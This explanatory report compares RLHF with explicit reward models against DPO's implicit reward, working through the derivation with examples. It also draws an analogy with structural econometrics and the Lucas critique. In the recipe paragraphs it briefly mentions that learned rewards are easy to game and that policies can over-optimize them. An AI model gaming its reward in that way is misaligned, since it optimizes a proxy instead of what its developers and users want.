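# Does removing the explicit reward model cost oversight and generalization?

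## Training from preferences with and without a reward model

Developers first train a large language model on many documents to predict the next token (a word or part of one), and then on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Neither step teaches the model which of two acceptable answers people would prefer, so developers also collect preference data. A person, or now often another language model, sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Liu, Fang and colleagues note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) that ChatGPT and Claude were both trained on human preferences.

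Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains on preferences in two stages. Developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, which gives any prompt and response a single score. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), skips the reward model. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs with a classification loss, so developers don't need to sample responses during training.

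Despite this saving, a developer who drops the reward model may lose some advantages. People can examine a separate reward model for faults and reuse it on another language model, and it may also generalize better to prompts and responses unlike those in the training data. There are roughly three positions on whether dropping it loses these advantages. The first is that the reward model is worth keeping because it records what people want independently of how any particular model answers, and so stays useful when circumstances change. The second is that nothing is lost, because anyone can compute a reward from the trained language model itself. The third is that a learned reward model also depends on the circumstances of its own training, so a developer who drops it loses less than its defenders suppose.

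### From comparisons to scores

Write x for a prompt, A for the response that the annotator preferred and B for the rejected one. RLHF and DPO rest on the same assumption about where the annotator's choice comes from, namely the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each response y has a hidden score r(x, y), and the chance that people prefer A to B depends on the two scores alone:

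P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives 95 percent. The assumption is strong because it does not allow for preferences that run in a circle, or for groups of annotators who want different things.

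To build an explicit reward model, developers usually take the fine-tuned language model and add a layer that puts out one number. They then adjust the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves it unchanged. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon ran one open reward model over three public preference datasets. The preferred responses averaged 17.06 in one dataset and −4.23 in another, but the team warns against ranking the datasets by these averages because the scale has no common zero.

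With a reward model in hand, the second stage of RLHF looks for the best policy. A policy, in machine learning, is the language model seen as a distribution over responses to each prompt. Write π for the policy in training and π₀ for the reference model, the language model from which preference training starts. RLHF seeks the π that maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

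over prompts x and over responses y that π itself writes. The first term is the score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Its average is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and the number β sets how heavy the penalty is. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto single high-scoring answers.

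Sampling discrete tokens is not differentiable, so developers use reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of the ones that scored well.

### How DPO does without the separate network

The derivation of DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. Fix a reward r and a single prompt x. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, and because r/β equals log exp(r/β), the two terms fit inside one logarithm. The task is now to minimize the average, over responses from π, of

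log( π(y | x) / [π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is the reference model's probability for a response, scaled up or down according to reward. It would be a probability distribution itself, except that its values over all possible responses do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it. The objective then becomes the KL divergence between π and this rescaled reference model, minus log Z(x), and log Z(x) does not depend on π at all. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the optimal policy is

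π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

A smaller β makes a response's probability more sensitive to its reward. One extra point of reward multiplies that probability, relative to other responses, by about 7.4 when β is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

As a recipe for training, the formula is of little use, since Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could possibly write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ candidate responses of a hundred tokens each. But one can read the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

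r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

This gives the reward for which a policy π would be optimal. The awkward term is still there, but it depends on the prompt and not on the response, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt. When Rafailov and colleagues put the expression into that model, β · log Z(x) appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that two language models can supply. Putting the policy in training in the place of the optimal one gives the loss:

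DPO loss = −log σ( β · log[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β · log[π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)] )

This is the reward-model loss with the network's score replaced by β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], which is called the implicit reward. The same paper also proves, under mild assumptions, that a reward of this form can represent any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows. The link between policy and reward is exact only for the optimal policy, and much of the later dispute is about how far real training falls short of that policy.

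Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, A is a short correct answer, B is a rambling one, the annotator preferred A, and β is 0.5. The probabilities below are invented. Real responses have far smaller ones because each is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, but the loss depends only on the ratios between probabilities.

| Response | Reference model | Policy after some training | Ratio | Implicit reward |
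|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.5 × log 1.5 = 0.20 |
| B (rejected) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.5 × log 0.25 = −0.69 |

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are 1, both implicit rewards are 0, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 0.50, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. After some training, the implicit rewards differ by 0.90, so the predicted chance rises to σ(0.90), about 0.71, and the loss falls to 0.34. An explicit reward model that scored A at 2.9 and B at 2.0 would have predicted the same 0.71. The training step also shrinks, because each pair's gradient is weighted by the probability that the implicit rewards give to the wrong choice, which has fallen from 0.50 to 0.29.

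The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model, rather than how likely the response is. If B's probability had fallen only to 0.035, the implicit reward would still have ranked A above B, although the policy would still have generated B more often than A. The loss also doesn't require A to become more probable. If A had dropped to 0.01 and B to about 0.0033, the loss would again have been 0.34. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes a DPO run on a small model in which the gap between the two responses widened while the preferred response's probability could drift downwards.

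### Three changes that come together

A developer who switches from RLHF to the original version of DPO changes three things at once, only one of which concerns the form of the reward.

Explicit and implicit reward models differ in how they compute the reward. An explicit reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number. It is separate from the policy and, once trained, stays fixed while the policy changes. Computing the implicit reward takes two language models, the policy and the reference model, and the reward changes with every training step because the policy being trained defines it.

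RLHF and DPO also differ in where the responses come from. In RLHF the policy writes new responses throughout training, called on-policy data, so the feedback applies to its current behavior. DPO in its original form uses a fixed set of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues have the reference model write them, so the pairs resemble the policy's own outputs at the start of training. But they expected developers to reuse public datasets written by other models, and proposed reducing the mismatch by first training the reference model on the preferred responses. Some developers now rely entirely on other models' responses. For the thinking version of the open model Olmo 3, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, took every preferred response from one outside model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected one from a much weaker model in the same family, with 0.6 billion. They reasoned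 that the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of either response.

However, the DPO loss does not require a fixed dataset. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) trains an open model family with a method it calls online DPO. For each new batch of prompts, the current policy writes several responses, a judge picks a good one and a bad one, and the policy is trained on that pair with the DPO loss. Lambert's book chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists the use of other models' responses among the main reasons people give for DPO's somewhat lower performance ceiling. If that is right, part of RLHF's lead is unrelated to having a separate reward model.

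The last change concerns prompts for which nobody has marked a preference. Once a reward model exists, the reinforcement learning stage needs only prompts. Chang and colleagues, for example, took 75,815 prompts from a well-known preference dataset, set aside its responses and labels, and let the policy write new responses for the reward model to score. DPO on a fixed dataset cannot use a prompt without a marked pair of responses. A reward model or a judge can mark pairs for new prompts, and DPO can then train on them, but the developer is still relying on an outside evaluator to produce the data.

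| Procedure | Reward in the training loss | Who writes the responses | Unlabelled prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Explicit | The policy in training | Usable |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Implicit | The reference model or other models | Not usable |
| DPO on fixed pairs that a reward model or judge marked | Implicit, fitted to the evaluator's choices | The reference model or other models | Usable |
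| Online DPO | Implicit, fitted to the evaluator's choices | The policy in training | Usable |

If RLHF performs better than DPO in a comparison on a fixed dataset, the result does not show which difference between the methods caused the improvement. Few comparisons of finished models hold the prompts and responses constant and vary only the reward, which would be necessary to isolate the separate reward model's contribution.

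### What developers use now

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 seldom rely on preferences alone. Much of the reinforcement learning now uses rewards that a program can check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual division, in which mathematics and code get verifiable rewards because there is a known solution to compare with, and open-ended tasks get rubrics. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that a language model assesses one at a time. The choice between DPO and an explicit reward model therefore now concerns the remaining qualities, such as tone, helpfulness and harmlessness.

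Ettinger and colleagues train Olmo 3's thinking model with supervised fine-tuning, then with DPO on a pool of 200,000 prompts, and finally with reinforcement learning on about 105,000 more. In the reinforcement learning stage, a program compares mathematical answers with a reference, runs code against tests and checks whether responses obey the stated constraints, while a language model scores general chat responses between 0 and 1. They also drop the KL penalty and report that this did not lead to over-optimization, where pushing a learned reward higher makes the responses worse. *Apertus 1.5* applies DPO after reinforcement learning. Its 8-billion-parameter model gets only online DPO, while its 70-billion-parameter model gets a round of DPO on fixed data before online DPO.

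At Amazon, Chang and colleagues chose an explicit reward model because they wanted the reward to apply to the policy's own responses rather than a fixed dataset. That reason supports on-policy data more than it supports a separate network. They run RLHF as the last of eight stages because a learned reward is the easiest kind to game, and they want to expose the policy to it as briefly as possible. The stage raised the model's win rate from 83.1 to 89.1 percent on a benchmark of hard open-ended prompts, and from 38.6 to 53.0 percent on creative writing. The team left out agentic tasks and prompts with complicated constraints because the reward model could not assess them reliably.

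NVIDIA also keeps an explicit reward model. Its reports on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) both list RLHF as a separate stage. In the Super recipe, RLHF follows the stage with verifiable rewards, which the developers describe as the primary stage. For a later model, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), the company used a reward model from the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to use a method that can produce a better one. The recipes above are consistent with his view but don't prove it, because none of these developers reports a full run with the other method for comparison. The recipes also come from makers of open models, and companies that keep their models closed may well do something else. Chang and colleagues complain that even open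 releases tend to describe this part of training in little detail.

A single pipeline can also use both explicit and implicit rewards. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA first trains a specialist copy of the Super model, the "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF. The reward model is generative: it reasons in text before scoring, and it compares each response with a fixed answer from another open model. The final Super model never trains directly against that reward model. On the alignment teacher's prompts, it writes its own responses and learns to match the teacher's probabilities token by token. Its training signal is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to its own. Because teacher and student start from the same checkpoint, this signal at the first training step is the teacher's implicit reward without the factor β.

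## Structural models, reduced-form models and the Lucas critique

Economists have faced a similar choice since at least the 1950s. They can estimate what people want and what constrains them, then derive behavior from that, or they can estimate only how behavior has varied with circumstances, which is simpler and takes fewer assumptions. Much of their dispute is about when the simpler estimate is enough. This section calls a government action an "intervention" rather than a "policy", the usual term in economics, because "policy" has a different meaning in machine learning.

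### A tax on a monopolist

Jacob Marschak belonged to the Cowles Commission, a research group that shaped modern econometrics, the statistical analysis of economic data. In 1953 he illustrated the choice with a monopolist who pays a tax. As *Slutsky meets Marschak* (Weyl, 2009) describes the example, the government might want to forecast the firm's profit or the tax revenue.

Suppose that the monopolist can sell q units at a price of p = 10 − q, and that each unit costs 2 to make. With a tax of t on each unit, profit is (10 − q − 2 − t) · q, which is largest when

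q = 4 − t/2

The firm therefore makes 4 units with no tax and 3 units with a tax of 2. Its profit falls from 16 to 9, and the government collects 6.

An economist who knew nothing about demand or costs could still find this equation. If the government had charged no tax in some years and a tax of 2 in others, a straight line through the two levels of output would give q = 4 − t/2, which forecasts 3.5 units at a tax of 1. The forecast assumes that output changes linearly between the observed taxes and that demand and costs stay the same.

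Suppose the government considers a price ceiling of 5, which it has never tried. The line has no term for a ceiling, so it can't be used to forecast the effect. The demand curve shows that buyers want 5 units at that price, and since each unit still sells for more than it costs, the monopolist makes all 5. We can't get that answer from records of taxes and output, because a different firm, facing demand of p = 12 − q and a unit cost of 4, would have responded to every tax in the same way.

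| Intervention | Output if p = 10 − q and unit cost is 2 | Output if p = 12 − q and unit cost is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 4 | 4 |
| Tax of 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Price ceiling of 5 | 5 | 7 |

Price records would distinguish the two firms. The first charges 6 without the tax and 7 with it, while the second charges 8 and 9. The tax moves each firm along its own demand curve, so two pairs of price and output are enough to draw the curve if it is a straight line. The economist can then calculate the unit cost by assuming that the firm maximizes profit. The forecast for the ceiling therefore requires more data than the forecast for the tax, as well as an assumption about the firm's goal.

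The equation that links output to the tax is a reduced-form model, which describes how an outcome varies with outside circumstances without recovering what produces it. The demand curve, the unit cost and the assumption of profit maximization together make up a structural model. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, notes that the meanings of both terms have changed. Economists now tend to call any explicit mathematical model of choice structural, but the Cowles economists reserved the word for a relationship that is invariant, meaning it stays the same under a given class of interventions.

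On the older definition, a relationship is structural only with respect to a given class of interventions. The equation q = 4 − t/2 is invariant to changes in the tax rate, so it is structural for those changes. It is not invariant to a price ceiling or to a subsidy that lowers the firm's costs. The demand curve is invariant to all three, but it would shift if the government banned a rival product.

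### Lucas's argument

By the 1970s economists were using large econometric models, with equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices, to advise governments on economy-wide interventions. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such models could forecast the next few quarters well and still give no useful information about the effects of alternative interventions.

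1. The equations describe people's decisions, such as how much households spend and how much firms invest.
2. Those decisions depend on what people expect of future prices, incomes and taxes.
3. What people expect depends on the rule by which the government acts. When they know that the rule has changed, they forecast differently.
4. A change of rule therefore changes their decisions, and with them the coefficients that economists estimated under the old rule.
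5. A simulation that inserts the new rule but keeps the old coefficients gives the wrong answer.

Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. Many economists read the curve as a trade-off that a government could exploit by accepting more inflation in return for more jobs. Lucas built a small model in which the same pattern appears in the data but the government can't exploit it.

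A producer in this model sees the price of its own good at once but learns the general price level only later. If its own price alone has risen, making more is worthwhile. If all prices have risen together, nothing real has changed. The producer has to guess how much of an unexpected price rise is its own. Let R be the variance of individual prices around the general level, and G the variance of the general level around what producers expected. The best guess attributes the share w = R / (R + G) to the producer's own good. If b measures how strongly production responds to a perceived rise in the good's relative price, then averaging over all producers gives

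output above trend = b · w · (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that b is 1, R equals G, and producers expect inflation of 2 percent. Then w is 0.5, and the data will follow the line 0.5 × inflation − 1. In a year with inflation of 4 percent, output is 1 percent above trend. An economist who fits this line finds a stable relationship and forecasts that holding inflation at 4 percent would keep output 1 percent above trend indefinitely. But once producers expect 4 percent, the line becomes 0.5 × inflation − 2, and output returns to trend. If the government's new behavior also makes inflation more erratic, so that G rises to three times R, w falls to 0.25 and the slope halves.

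The slope the economist estimated was the product of b and w. Lucas expected b to be fairly stable, since it reflects technology and people's willingness to work more now and less later. He saw no reason for R to vary with how demand is managed, but G and expected inflation do. In this model, the intervention changes the slope and intercept of the fitted line but leaves b and R unchanged.

Economists had tested whether the trade-off was permanent by adding earlier inflation to the equation and summing the coefficients. Lucas showed that this test fails too. Suppose that half of one year's inflation tends to carry over into the next. With the numbers above, the coefficients then sum to 0.25, which suggests that each extra point of inflation permanently raises output by a quarter of a percent, even though the permanent gain is zero. Collecting more data under the same rule would only make this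 estimate more precise.

The size of such errors depends on the case. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of tax credits for business investment, assuming that firms regard every change in the credit as permanent. But governments often make such credits temporary to encourage firms to invest sooner. Lucas assumed a cost of capital of 14 percent and depreciation of 15 percent a year, and calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit would raise firms' desired capital stock about seven times as much as a permanent one. The ratio was about 4.5 for a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one. He thought that allowing for delays in investment would lower these figures somewhat.

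Lucas thought that if a government adopts a rule that people know and understand, economists can try to estimate how decisions depend on the rule and use that to forecast its effects. Even a structural model doesn't help with a series of unannounced moves. Lucas thought nobody could forecast their effects, because an outside observer has no way to know what people expect of them.

### Heckman's three questions and Marschak's maxim

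A government can ask different things about an intervention, and they call for different amounts of structure. Heckman distinguishes three questions.

| Question | Example with the monopolist | What the answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| What did a past intervention do? | How much did the tax of 2 reduce output? | A comparison of output with and without the tax, other things being equal |
| What would it do in another setting? | How much would the same tax reduce output in a country with higher costs? | Knowledge of how the settings differ and how the difference affects the firm |
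| What would an untried intervention do? | How would a price ceiling change output? | The demand curve, the unit cost and the firm's aim |

In Heckman's view, the tradition that takes the randomized experiment as its ideal answers only the first question, whereas structural econometrics tries to answer all three. Still, he advises estimating no more than the question needs, a rule he calls Marschak's maxim. He credits Marschak with the observation that many questions require only some combination of the structural parameters, which is often far easier to estimate than the parameters themselves.

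A government that wants to raise as much revenue as possible from the monopolist must maximize t · (4 − t/2), which gives a tax of 4 and revenue of 8. The constant 4 in this expression is half the difference between the demand intercept of 10 and the unit cost of 2, but the government needs only this combination, not the two separate values. It does have to assume that the line 4 − t/2 still holds outside the range of taxes it has tried.

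The maxim can even help with an intervention that has no precedent. Heckman describes an analysis of college attendance by Stephen Cameron and Christopher Taber. Suppose that students enroll when the expected gain in earnings exceeds the cost, so only the difference between the two matters. A cut in tuition then has the same effect on enrollment as an equal rise in the expected gain. An economist who has seen tuition vary can therefore forecast the response to a change in the gain, even if the gain has never changed before. The forecast assumes that students treat a dollar of tuition and a dollar of expected earnings alike, which a student who can't borrow might not do.

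Sometimes no such shortcut exists. Past variation in wages is enough to learn how wages affect hours of work, Galiani and Pantano (2021) write in *Structural Models*. But to forecast the effect of a country's first income tax, with several brackets and rates, an economist may need to estimate people's preferences between income and leisure, because the tax changes the whole set of combinations of the two that they can choose from.

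### The case for credible designs

A structural model's wider applicability is useful only if its estimates are right, and by the 1980s many economists doubted that they were. Published estimates of how taxes affect work, or how unions affect wages, varied widely with technical assumptions, and Heckman calls some of them absurd. In an earlier survey, *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (1999), he judged the structural approach's empirical record mixed at best, with few stable parameters found after decades of work.

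Robert LaLonde's 1986 study did much to spread the doubt. An American training program, the National Supported Work Demonstration, had randomly assigned disadvantaged workers to either a training group or a control group. Comparing the two groups gave a trustworthy estimate of the training's effect on earnings. LaLonde then replaced the control group with workers from two national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have had to do, and applied the standard statistical corrections for differences between those workers and the trainees. As Todd and Wolpin (2020) recount in *The Best of Both Worlds*, the corrections produced widely different estimates that were far from the experimental result.

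Later work reduced the problem but did not remove it. Heckman and Joseph Hotz proposed applying each method to earnings from before the training, when the true effect must be zero, and discarding any method that found an effect. Heckman writes that the remaining methods closely matched the experiment, but Todd and Wolpin write that a wide range of estimates remained. Other economists reported that matching each trainee with a similar worker came close to the experimental result, but Jeffrey Smith and Todd found that this depended heavily on which trainees the analysis included.

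Most of the methods LaLonde tested did not model in detail how people choose. They were ways to answer Heckman's first question without random assignment. So although economists often cite his finding against structural models, it counts equally against reduced-form studies comparing groups that differed from the start.

Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke drew the lesson that research design matters most. In 2010 they declared a "credibility revolution" in empirical economics, as researchers came to rely on experiments and natural experiments, events that expose some people to an intervention and not others more or less by chance. With such a design, readers can see where the comparison comes from and judge whether it is fair. Heckman, who criticizes this school at length, grants that it makes fewer statistical assumptions and that other researchers can more easily replicate and probe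 its results. Structural economists also can't avoid the problem that two models may fit the past equally well but disagree about an untried intervention, as the two monopolists do about the price ceiling. Nobody can check which model is right until someone tries the intervention.

Michael Keane replies in *Structural vs. Atheoretic Approaches to Econometrics* that experimentalists assume as much as structural economists but leave their assumptions unstated. His example is one of the experimentalists' most admired designs, Angrist's study of the Vietnam draft. The American government drew birth dates at random to decide which young men it could draft. Angrist divided the difference in later earnings between eligible and ineligible men by the difference in their rates of service. He concluded that service had reduced the annual earnings of white veterans by about 15 percent.

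In Keane's counterexample, which uses invented numbers, every man would earn 100 without military service. Service would raise earnings to 120 for one man in five, and these men volunteer whatever their lottery number. It would lower earnings to 80 for the rest, who serve only if drafted. Of those who are eligible, a fifth are drafted.

| Group | Share who serve | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
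| Eligible | 0.36 | 100.8 |
| Not eligible | 0.20 | 104.0 |

Angrist's method divides the difference in earnings, −3.2, by the difference in service, 0.16, and gives a loss of 20, but the average effect of service across all men is a loss of 12. The volunteers drop out of the calculation because they serve in both groups. If the army accepted no volunteers and drafted a fifth of all eligible men, the same method would give 12.

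A defender of the design can answer that 20 is the correct figure for the men whom the draft compelled to serve, which is how Angrist and Guido Imbens had proposed to interpret such estimates. That answer is sound, but the figure still depends on whether men may volunteer. Ending volunteering would change it, much as a new rule changes the coefficients in Lucas's examples. Keane adds that the lower earnings may not be due to service alone, because a low lottery number might itself have changed men's lives, for instance by leading some to stay in school to avoid the draft.

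Keane shows that both camps need assumptions, but that doesn't mean the assumptions are equally risky. A lottery ensures that eligible and ineligible men are alike on average before the draft, whereas no procedure ensures that people maximize the function an economist has chosen. In his comments on Keane's paper (2010), John Rust largely sides with Keane but suggests a standard that either camp could accept: whether a model fits the data better than its competitors and forecasts more accurately outside the sample.

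### Testing structural models

Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin applied that standard in 2006 to PROGRESA, a Mexican program that paid poor families to keep their children in school. The government had randomly chosen which villages would receive the money first. Todd and Wolpin built a model of how parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether to send each child to school or to work. They fitted it without using data on any family that had received the subsidy, forecast the subsidy's effects, and compared the forecast with what happened in the subsidized villages.

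A simplified example shows how to forecast the effect of a school subsidy that no family in the data has received. Take a family with an income of 100 whose child could earn 20 by working. If the government pays 5 for school attendance, the family has 105 when the child studies and 120 when the child works. An unsubsidized family with an income of 105 whose child could earn 15 faces the same two amounts. If families don't care where their money comes from, the two should on average make the same choice, so researchers can predict the subsidy's effect from the choices of unsubsidized families with different incomes and child wages. The method fails if parents in places with low child wages also value school more.

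Todd and Wolpin's forecasts tracked the experimental results. This is more convincing because they fitted the model without the treated families, so they couldn't adjust their assumptions to match the known results. But the case was favorable, because families in the data already differed in what they gave up by sending a child to school, and the subsidy changed that same quantity. Todd and Wolpin also used the model to compare other payment schedules and found one that it predicted would raise average schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment could not check that prediction because it had tried only one schedule.

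Structural models have a weaker record when a central bank changes its behavior. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Keynesian economists whose models Lucas had attacked mostly accepted his logic and asked whether the effect was large enough to matter. Franco Modigliani said he objected to the applications, not the principles. Edmond Malinvaud thought people take account of a change in government behavior only when it affects them directly. Younger Keynesians tested their equations on data from the 1970s and early 1980s and concluded that the instability Lucas had predicted was absent.

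*Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) compares three small models of the American economy to address this dispute. Economists call parameters deep when they are supposed to describe preferences and technology, and therefore to stay the same when the policy rule changes. Each model has one equation for inflation, one for output and one for the interest rate that the Federal Reserve sets. The backward-looking model uses the kind of equation that Lucas criticized, in which inflation and output depend on their own past values. In the two forward-looking models, they depend on what people expect next, in equations that other economists had derived from optimizing behavior. One of these also allows shocks to persist from quarter to quarter.

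Estrella and Fuhrer used data from 1966 to 1997 and looked for breaks in late 1979, 1982 and 1987, when the Federal Reserve changed its procedures or its chairman. For each model, they tested whether the inflation and output equations fitted significantly better when their coefficients could differ before and after a break. The table gives the probability of an improvement at least as large as the observed one if the coefficients had stayed the same, so a small number is evidence of instability.

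| Model | Break in 1979 | Breaks at all three dates | One break at an unspecified date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| Forward-looking | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻²³ | below 0.001 |
| Forward-looking, persistent shocks | 0.0015 | 0.013 | below 0.001 |

The backward-looking model passed the test at the known dates, and both forward-looking models failed. When the test searched for the date at which a break was most evident, the backward-looking model also failed, though by a much smaller margin. Estrella and Fuhrer conclude that none of the three models can be considered stable over the whole period.

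The extreme figures for the simpler forward-looking model should be read with caution. Its instability came entirely from the constants in its equations, which shifted with the average levels of inflation and output. It also fit the data badly. Its predictions of inflation before the 1979 break had a correlation of −0.75 with actual inflation, compared with 0.80 for the backward-looking model. A model that fits people's behavior this poorly is unlikely to contain their true preferences.

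These results don't refute Lucas, who argued only that parameters which really describe preferences and technology would survive a change of policy rule. If a modeler specifies the wrong preferences or is wrong about how people form expectations, the supposedly deep parameters will shift too. Conversely, Estrella and Fuhrer argue that the backward-looking model may have held up because the Federal Reserve's past changes were too modest to alter its coefficients much, so its record is weak evidence of how it would perform after a larger change.

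## The case for keeping a separate reward model

Defenders of a separate reward model argue that a description of what people want stays useful when circumstances change. Reinforcement learning researchers made this argument long before anyone trained a language model on preferences, and structural economists make a similar one.

### The reward as a portable description of a task

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked how to infer the reward that a behavior maximizes, an approach that became known as inverse reinforcement learning. Imitation learning instead copies the behavior itself. Ng and Russell thought inferring the reward was worthwhile because a reward function often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior".

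A commuter's usual route is like a policy, and her dislike of hills, tolls and slow traffic is like a reward. If a bridge on the route closes, she can no longer use that route, but her preferences still determine which alternative is best. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google inferred such preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

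Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving, where copying an expert's path doesn't work because the traffic is different each time. They assumed that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. They wrote that all of reinforcement learning rests on the presupposition that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Later writers often drop the word "presupposition", as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* does when it quotes a nearly identical line from Ng and Russell.

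Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds even if their algorithm never recovers the expert's true reward. The algorithm looks for a policy that produces the same features as the expert on average, such as the same rate of collisions and the same share of time in the middle lane. The reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of these features, so two policies with the same averages earn the same reward whatever the weights are. The learner therefore performs about as well as the expert. As Marschak's maxim implies, knowing the weights becomes necessary only when the environment changes and the expert's old behavior is no longer the best available.

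Rawat and Rust give an example with a simulated four-legged ant. One method trained the ant to match an expert's behavior. When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, it failed completely. A second method inferred a reward and tried to remove whatever depended on the ant's original body. With that reward, an ant with two disabled legs learned to crawl. The first method also computes a score during training, but the score depends on how the original body moved. So to generalize, a reward must be independent of the circumstances in which it was learned, not just separate from the policy. The second method guarantees this independence only under restrictive assumptions.

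Researchers are now more cautious in claiming that a learned reward transfers to new environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a copied policy is tied to the dynamics of its training, while a reward can transfer "in principle". *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of behavior, nobody can guarantee transfer even to a slightly different environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that a reward can transfer if the learner observes two experts in sufficiently different environments.

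RLHF inherited the separation between learning a goal and learning how to achieve it, but it learns the goal from comparisons instead of demonstrations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, people compared short clips of an agent's behavior, and the agent learned Atari games and simulated locomotion with human feedback on about 0.1 percent of its interactions. Leike, Krueger and colleagues turned this approach into a research program in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They distinguish the "What?", which the reward model learns from people, from the "How?", which the policy learns by trial and error. They argue that if we understand the reward, we know what the agent is optimizing for and can check it against what its users want.

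### The economic terms applied to training

Rawat and Rust liken structural econometrics to inverse reinforcement learning and reduced-form econometrics to imitation learning. They describe an agent's decision rule as a reduced-form model and cite Lucas for the view that structural models are better at forecasting the effects of new interventions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces DPO back to economists' models of discrete choice. The table below applies the comparison to the choice between RLHF and DPO. This matching of terms is original to this report and is only an analogy.

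| Economics | Training on preferences |
|---|---|
| People's preferences | The reward |
| The decision rule they follow | The trained policy |
| The environment, such as prices and government rules | The reference model, beta and the prompts |
| An intervention | A new reference model, a different beta or new prompts |
| A structural forecast | Working out the best policy for the new environment from the same reward |
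| A reduced-form forecast | Expecting the old policy to remain suitable |

The formula for the optimal policy shows how the parts combine. If we divide its value for response A by its value for response B, Z(x) cancels, and taking logarithms gives

log[π(A | x) / π(B | x)] = log[π₀(A | x) / π₀(B | x)] + [r(x, A) − r(x, B)] / β

The policy on the left combines the reward with the reference model and beta, much as the slope in Lucas's example combined people's willingness to produce with the variability of inflation. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. In the first case, A's reward is one point higher than B's, beta is 0.5, and the reference model generates A 20 percent of the time. In the second, the rewards are equal, but the reference model generates A 65 percent of the time.

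| How often the optimal policy writes A | A's reward is one point higher | Equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 65% | 65% |
| Beta halved to 0.25 | 93% | 65% |
| New reference model that writes both equally often | 88% | 50% |

The trained policies are identical, so nobody can tell from the policy alone what training should produce after a change of beta or reference model. A developer can work this out from the reward, or from the policy if they have kept the original reference model and know beta. Defenders of DPO base their argument on the second option.

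The prompts also belong to the environment because a real network trains on a limited set of them and has to extrapolate to the rest. In theory the mix of prompts makes no difference, since the formula gives the best distribution for each prompt separately. With a reliable reward, a developer can train the policy further on prompts outside that set.

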